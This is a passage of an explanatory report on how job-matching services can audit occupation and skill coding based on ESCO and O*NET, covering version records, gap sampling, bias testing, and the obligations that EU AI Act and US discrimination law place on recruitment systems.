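Matching services could make their decisions as easy to challenge as a disability denial that names specific jobs, but they would need to keep good records and test each step between the CV and the ranked list.

### Recording the release and looking up the codes

A matching service can easily store the release number beside every code, so that a profile contains "ESCO 1.2.1, 2423.3" instead of "2423.3". It would also record the crosswalk and coding model version it used. If someone complains in March about a rejection from the previous autumn, staff can then reload the old data and repeat the calculation. They can also see that a dishwasher's "Zone 1" dates from before O*NET merged its lowest two Job Zones.

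A program can also look up each code in the recorded release and reject any that don't exist, which matters most when a language model writes the codes. In the October 2024 tests by Achananuparp and Lim, seven models were much better at giving the first two digits of an O*NET code than all eight digits. An invented code can therefore start correctly and look plausible at a glance, but a lookup will reject it. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the lookup takes so little computing that it is still worth keeping.

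Neither check catches a real code attached to the wrong person, or an entry that was wrong from the day the maintainers published it.

### Counting the titles and skills with no good entry

A nearest-label search nearly always returns something, so a service can't learn what a taxonomy omits by counting successful matches. Someone has to take a random sample of job titles and skill phrases and decide whether any entry fits them, whatever the program chose. Suppose 30 titles in a sample of 300 have no suitable entry. The share is 10%, and its margin of error is:

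margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

This gives about 3.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 7% and 13%.

Reviewers should separate phrases that are too vague from phrases that ESCO or O*NET has no entry for. The service can clarify vague phrases by asking the applicant for detail, while phrases without an entry need a new one. Two people should judge part of the sample independently, since even trained coders often disagree.

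The count covers only what people wrote down, so it misses someone who left years of caring for a parent off a CV. It also misses entries that have the right name but the wrong skills or outdated tasks. To find those, the service would have to ask people in each occupation to read its entry, perhaps starting with the ten occupations that account for most of the service's vacancies.

### Letting the program decline

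A program can leave a job uncoded when its confidence falls below a threshold, as JobHop did with Flemish CVs. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, which people can test by checking a sample of the codes. Of 200 codes with a confidence of about 0.8, roughly 160 should be right. If only 110 are, the scores are too high and the threshold needs to rise.

Declining to match a job title helps when the title is vague or the occupation is missing, but not when a label is faulty. With the older copy of ESCO, a CV that says "human resources manager" exactly matches one of the officer occupation's labels, so nothing would prompt the program to decline.

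Where a service uses a language model, running it twice on the same input can reveal doubtful cases. *Bias in the Tails* tested four models by having them summarise the same CVs under different names, then again with the name unchanged. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name produced an unusually large change in the tone of the evaluation, a second run with the same name also produced a change that large. A service could use repeat runs to choose cases for a person to review, without knowing anyone's race or sex. This check would miss a wrong occupation code that the model gives both times.

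The service must also keep considering applicants who have no occupation code, either by comparing the text of their CVs with the job ad or by asking them to choose a code. If the ranking treats a missing code as a mismatch, declining to assign one doesn't help them.

### Accuracy by language, sector and group

A program's overall accuracy can look good even when it works badly for one group. If it codes 80% of 9,000 CVs correctly in a country's main language and 40% of 1,000 CVs in another, its overall accuracy is 76%. Measuring accuracy separately by language can reveal a shortage of alternative labels, and measuring it by sector can show where the taxonomy lacks detail. Small groups need to make up a larger share of the sample than of users, because an accuracy of 60% measured on 50 CVs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

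These accuracy figures have a flaw that a larger sample won't fix, because the "correct" codes come from the same taxonomy the program uses. If annotators gave every data labeller a clerical code, a program that did the same would score 100% for data labellers. Accuracy could therefore be highest for the people whose work the taxonomy describes worst. The service should publish each group's accuracy alongside the share of its job titles that have no good entry in the taxonomy.

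### Showing people their codes

Applicants know what their jobs involve, so a service can catch many errors by showing them the code it assigned and the skills it inferred. A people partner coded as a human resources manager could change the code to human resources officer. The trainee with three months' experience could remove skills that came with the job title. Employers should see the codes on their vacancies too, since a mistake on either side can prevent a match.

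The menu needs a "none of these" option with a text box, or gaps in the taxonomy will stay hidden. The service should also keep the original code beside the correction. If 40 people correct "people partner" the same way, the taxonomy probably lacks a label.

Some applicants will skip the page or claim skills they don't have. Others will misread terms such as "labour legislation" and "employment law", which ESCO distinguishes. Corrections are therefore good evidence about titles but weaker evidence about skills.

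EU data protection law gives people the right to see the personal data organisations hold about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. An occupation code on someone's profile describes that person, so these rights should cover it even if the service has no correction page.

### Reporting faults to the maintainers

A correction in ESCO or O*NET reaches every service that updates its copy. A useful error report gives the release, the code, the fault and the number of CVs and vacancies it affects. These counts matter because the European Commission has used vacancy data to settle disputes about individual skills. A missing occupation still can't be added until the next major version.

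In the meantime, a service can add its own entry under its own identifier and link it to the nearest official code as a broader match. It should never put new content under an official code, because other services would interpret that code differently. Reporting can't fix faults that nobody has noticed. Companies also have little incentive to report, since the one that does the work shares the benefit with its competitors. Public employment services have more reason to report faults.

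### A framework for finding bias in skill profiles

Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, argue that checking the final ranking is too late, because the bias may already be in the skill profile. They concentrate on chatbots that ask people about their work. A chatbot may credit fewer skills to people who describe themselves cautiously or write in a second language. The framework, published in July 2026, recommends expressing the extracted skills in ESCO's terms and then testing them in three ways:

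1. An audit of past data counts how often each skill, or group of related skills, went to people of each sex, ethnic origin, age group and so on. It flags skills whose shares differ substantially from the population's.
2. A wording test replaces gender-coded expressions in interview transcripts, such as pronouns and stereotyped job names, with their counterparts. The program then extracts the skills again. If "cleaning" appears less often once the feminine wording has gone, the program is reacting to gender.
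3. A stereotype test adds stereotypical phrases to neutral transcripts and checks whether the extracted skills move towards those that the group has received in the past.

If a developer tested each of ESCO's 13,939 skills separately at the usual 5% significance level, about 700 would look skewed by chance alone. Forster and colleagues suggest grouping skills by ESCO's hierarchy, which reduces the number of tests but can hide opposite skews. For example, a group of two equally common skills, one assigned to women 90% of the time and the other 10%, averages 50%. They therefore recommend looking inside any group whose skills vary widely.

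The audit can't show whether a skew comes from the taxonomy, the extraction program or real differences in people's work. It also counts only skills that ESCO lists. If ESCO omitted a skill that mostly women have, nobody's profile would contain it and the audit would show no skew for it.

The wording test can detect one kind of taxonomy fault, where a feminine title such as "boulangère" doesn't lead to the same entry as the masculine one. But if ESCO omits an occupation altogether, both versions fail in the same way and the test shows no difference.

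The framework holds a profile until someone corrects it if the profile has missing fields or unresolved contradictions, or misrepresents the person in a way linked to a protected characteristic. It logs less serious problems, which then influence the ranking stage. In that stage, three separate programs rank the matches for the candidate, the company and the regulator, and a voting rule combines the lists. The regulator's program can move matches up or down to balance groups, but only among jobs that suit the candidate. If the skew comes from a missing ESCO entry, this re-ranking would make the results look fairer without adding the entry.

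Nobody has tested the complete framework on real data. Its figures, such as "cleaning" going to female-coded profiles 87% of the time, are illustrations. Forster and colleagues leave the thresholds and voting rules open, and warn that strict limits could stop some people from getting any recommendations. The individual tests are simple enough for a service to run now without the voting system.

### Why test CVs made from O*NET can't show what O*NET omits

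Auditors often use artificial CVs because they can change one detail and hold the rest constant. But if the CVs come from the taxonomy, the test leaves out everything the taxonomy leaves out. *Bias in the Tails* (April 2026) shows how this happens.

The researchers started with about 3,000 artificial career histories coded in ESCO. They removed every career containing a job that didn't convert to an O*NET code, which left 2,413. Only 77% of the ESCO titles had a conversion, even after they tried indirect routes through older American classifications. They then dropped careers with fewer than two jobs and occupations with too little task data. The final set had 1,073 CVs and 232 job titles, less than a quarter of O*NET's 1,016 occupations.

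The duties on the CVs are also copied word for word from O*NET. The choice of vacancies depended on O*NET too, because the researchers searched job sites for each CV's most recent job title, which came from O*NET, and kept the adverts that a language model rated as close matches.

This design suited a study of whether an applicant's name changes what a language model writes, but it would be a poor test of a matching program's coverage. Suppose a program recognises 90% of the duties that O*NET lists and no others. A test using CVs made from O*NET would put its coverage at 90%. In the Stanford interviews with workers in six occupations, O*NET covered 79% of the tasks in a separate set of workers' reports. At that rate, the program would recognise 0.79 × 0.90, or about 71%, of what people actually do.

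Swapping the name on a CV can't reveal the difference either, because both versions lack the same duties. An audit could find it by starting from people's own accounts of their work, including people whose jobs the service failed to code, and only then looking for taxonomy entries.

### Recruitment systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data, records, accuracy and human oversight.

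The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to the systems in earlier sections. In it, an employment agency's program uses CVs, job requirements and "occupational classifications" to rank candidates for vacancies or suggest vacancies to jobseekers. The draft classifies this program as high-risk, even if a caseworker reviews the results. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

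The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. Under the draft, a program that only converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories may qualify. But the draft treats linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by selling an occupation-coding module separately for use in a ranking system.

Inferring skills makes an exemption even less likely. The draft excludes profiling from the exemption, and profiling includes placing people in categories to predict their ability to perform a task. Adding skills to a CV because of its occupation code seems to fit that description. For vacancies, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of requirements may be exempt, but one that generates the required skills itself is not. A program that uses AI to assign a vacancy an occupation code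 and then fills in ESCO's essential skills looks much more like the second tool.

### The Act's data-quality duties, and when they start

Article 10 of the Act covers the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. As the European Commission's *Article 10* sets it out, the data must fit the system's purpose and represent the people it is meant for well enough, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Several of the duties apply directly to problems with ESCO and O*NET:

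- Developers must document what they assume the data measure. O*NET's ratings, for example, are averages for an occupation and may not describe a particular job.
- They must identify gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.
- They must examine the data for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Coding vacancies with ESCO and then using the codes to decide what ESCO lacks would be such a case.
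- They must take account of the place where people will use the system, which makes it harder to justify using American ratings unchanged in Europe.

How far Article 10 applies depends on how a service uses the taxonomy. According to the Act's Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the quality standard also covers the labels in the data.

| Use of ESCO or O*NET | Probable reach of Article 10 |
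|---|---|
| Training a model on ESCO's job titles, or on sentences written for its skills | The training, validation and test data, including the labels |
| Searching ESCO as a list with a trained model | The model's training, validation and test data, but not clearly the list itself |
| Comparing codes by fixed rules, with no trained model | Only the test data, if the program counts as AI at all |

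The Commission's summary of the article extends the duties to all data sets, even where no training takes place, but the binding text limits them in that case to test data (paragraph 6). A faulty list could still put a provider in breach of the Act's separate requirements on risk management and accuracy, which apply to the whole system.

None of these duties binds recruitment systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

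The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had come out and the others were still in development.

The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the original text set an August 2030 deadline for systems for public authorities. It is unclear whether moving to a new ESCO release would count as a significant change. If companies think it might, some could delay the update and keep old errors in use for longer.

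The Omnibus has already made it easier to check accuracy by ethnic origin, health or disability. Data on these characteristics has special legal protection in the EU, which makes accuracy for those groups hard to report. The Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Data on sex and age doesn't have this special protection, so a service needs no such permission to check accuracy by sex or age.

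### American rules on job-related selection

US federal law has no data-quality duty like Article 10. Instead, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, if a selection method excludes a disproportionate share of people of one sex or race, for example, the employer has to show that the method is job-related and necessary for the business. Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 suggest, as a rule of thumb, looking more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

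Because the focus is on the position, O*NET is weak evidence by itself. An employer who rejects applicants for lacking a skill that O*NET rates highly would still have to show that the specific job needs it. Employers can use O*NET to decide what to check when they analyse a job, but someone still has to examine the job itself.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this kind of liability. The order did not change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

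Some states and cities have rules of their own:

- In Illinois, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for it.
- In California, regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years.
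- In Texas, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibits AI systems that someone develops or uses with the intent to discriminate. A discriminatory effect is not enough to prove intent.
- New York City began enforcing a law in July 2023 that requires an independent bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools.

These rules set no standard for occupational data. New York's audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not detect a missing ESCO or O*NET entry that harms all those groups equally. California's record-keeping rule may be more useful for tracing such an error, if the records include the codes and the release they came from.

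### Terms of use, and who is responsible for an error

O*NET publishes its database under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Anyone may copy, change or sell the data if they credit the source and indicate their changes, but the data comes without a warranty. O*NET intends the results of its career tests, such as the Interest Profiler, for career exploration and advises against using them to make hiring decisions. This advice doesn't apply to the occupational ratings, which developers may use for matching.

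ESCO is also free. A service that uses it must acknowledge it, and anyone who adapts it must label the result as modified, which would include a copy with local entries. The Commission's general rules on reusing its documents exclude liability for the consequences of reuse. But EU countries must adopt ESCO or map their own lists to it for EURES, so an employment service can be legally required to send ESCO codes and have little prospect of a claim against the Commission if an entry is wrong.

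Responsibility then falls on whoever builds or uses the matching system. Under the AI Act, the provider will be mainly responsible for managing the data, and Article 10 contains no exception for data from a public body. In the United States, employers are responsible for the selection methods they use, and software companies may be too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

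A provider could probably defend itself over a mistake in ESCO that no reasonable check would have found, since Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only as far as possible. It would have a much weaker case if the Commission had already corrected the entry and listed the change in a delta file, or if O*NET had flagged the rating as too imprecise to use.
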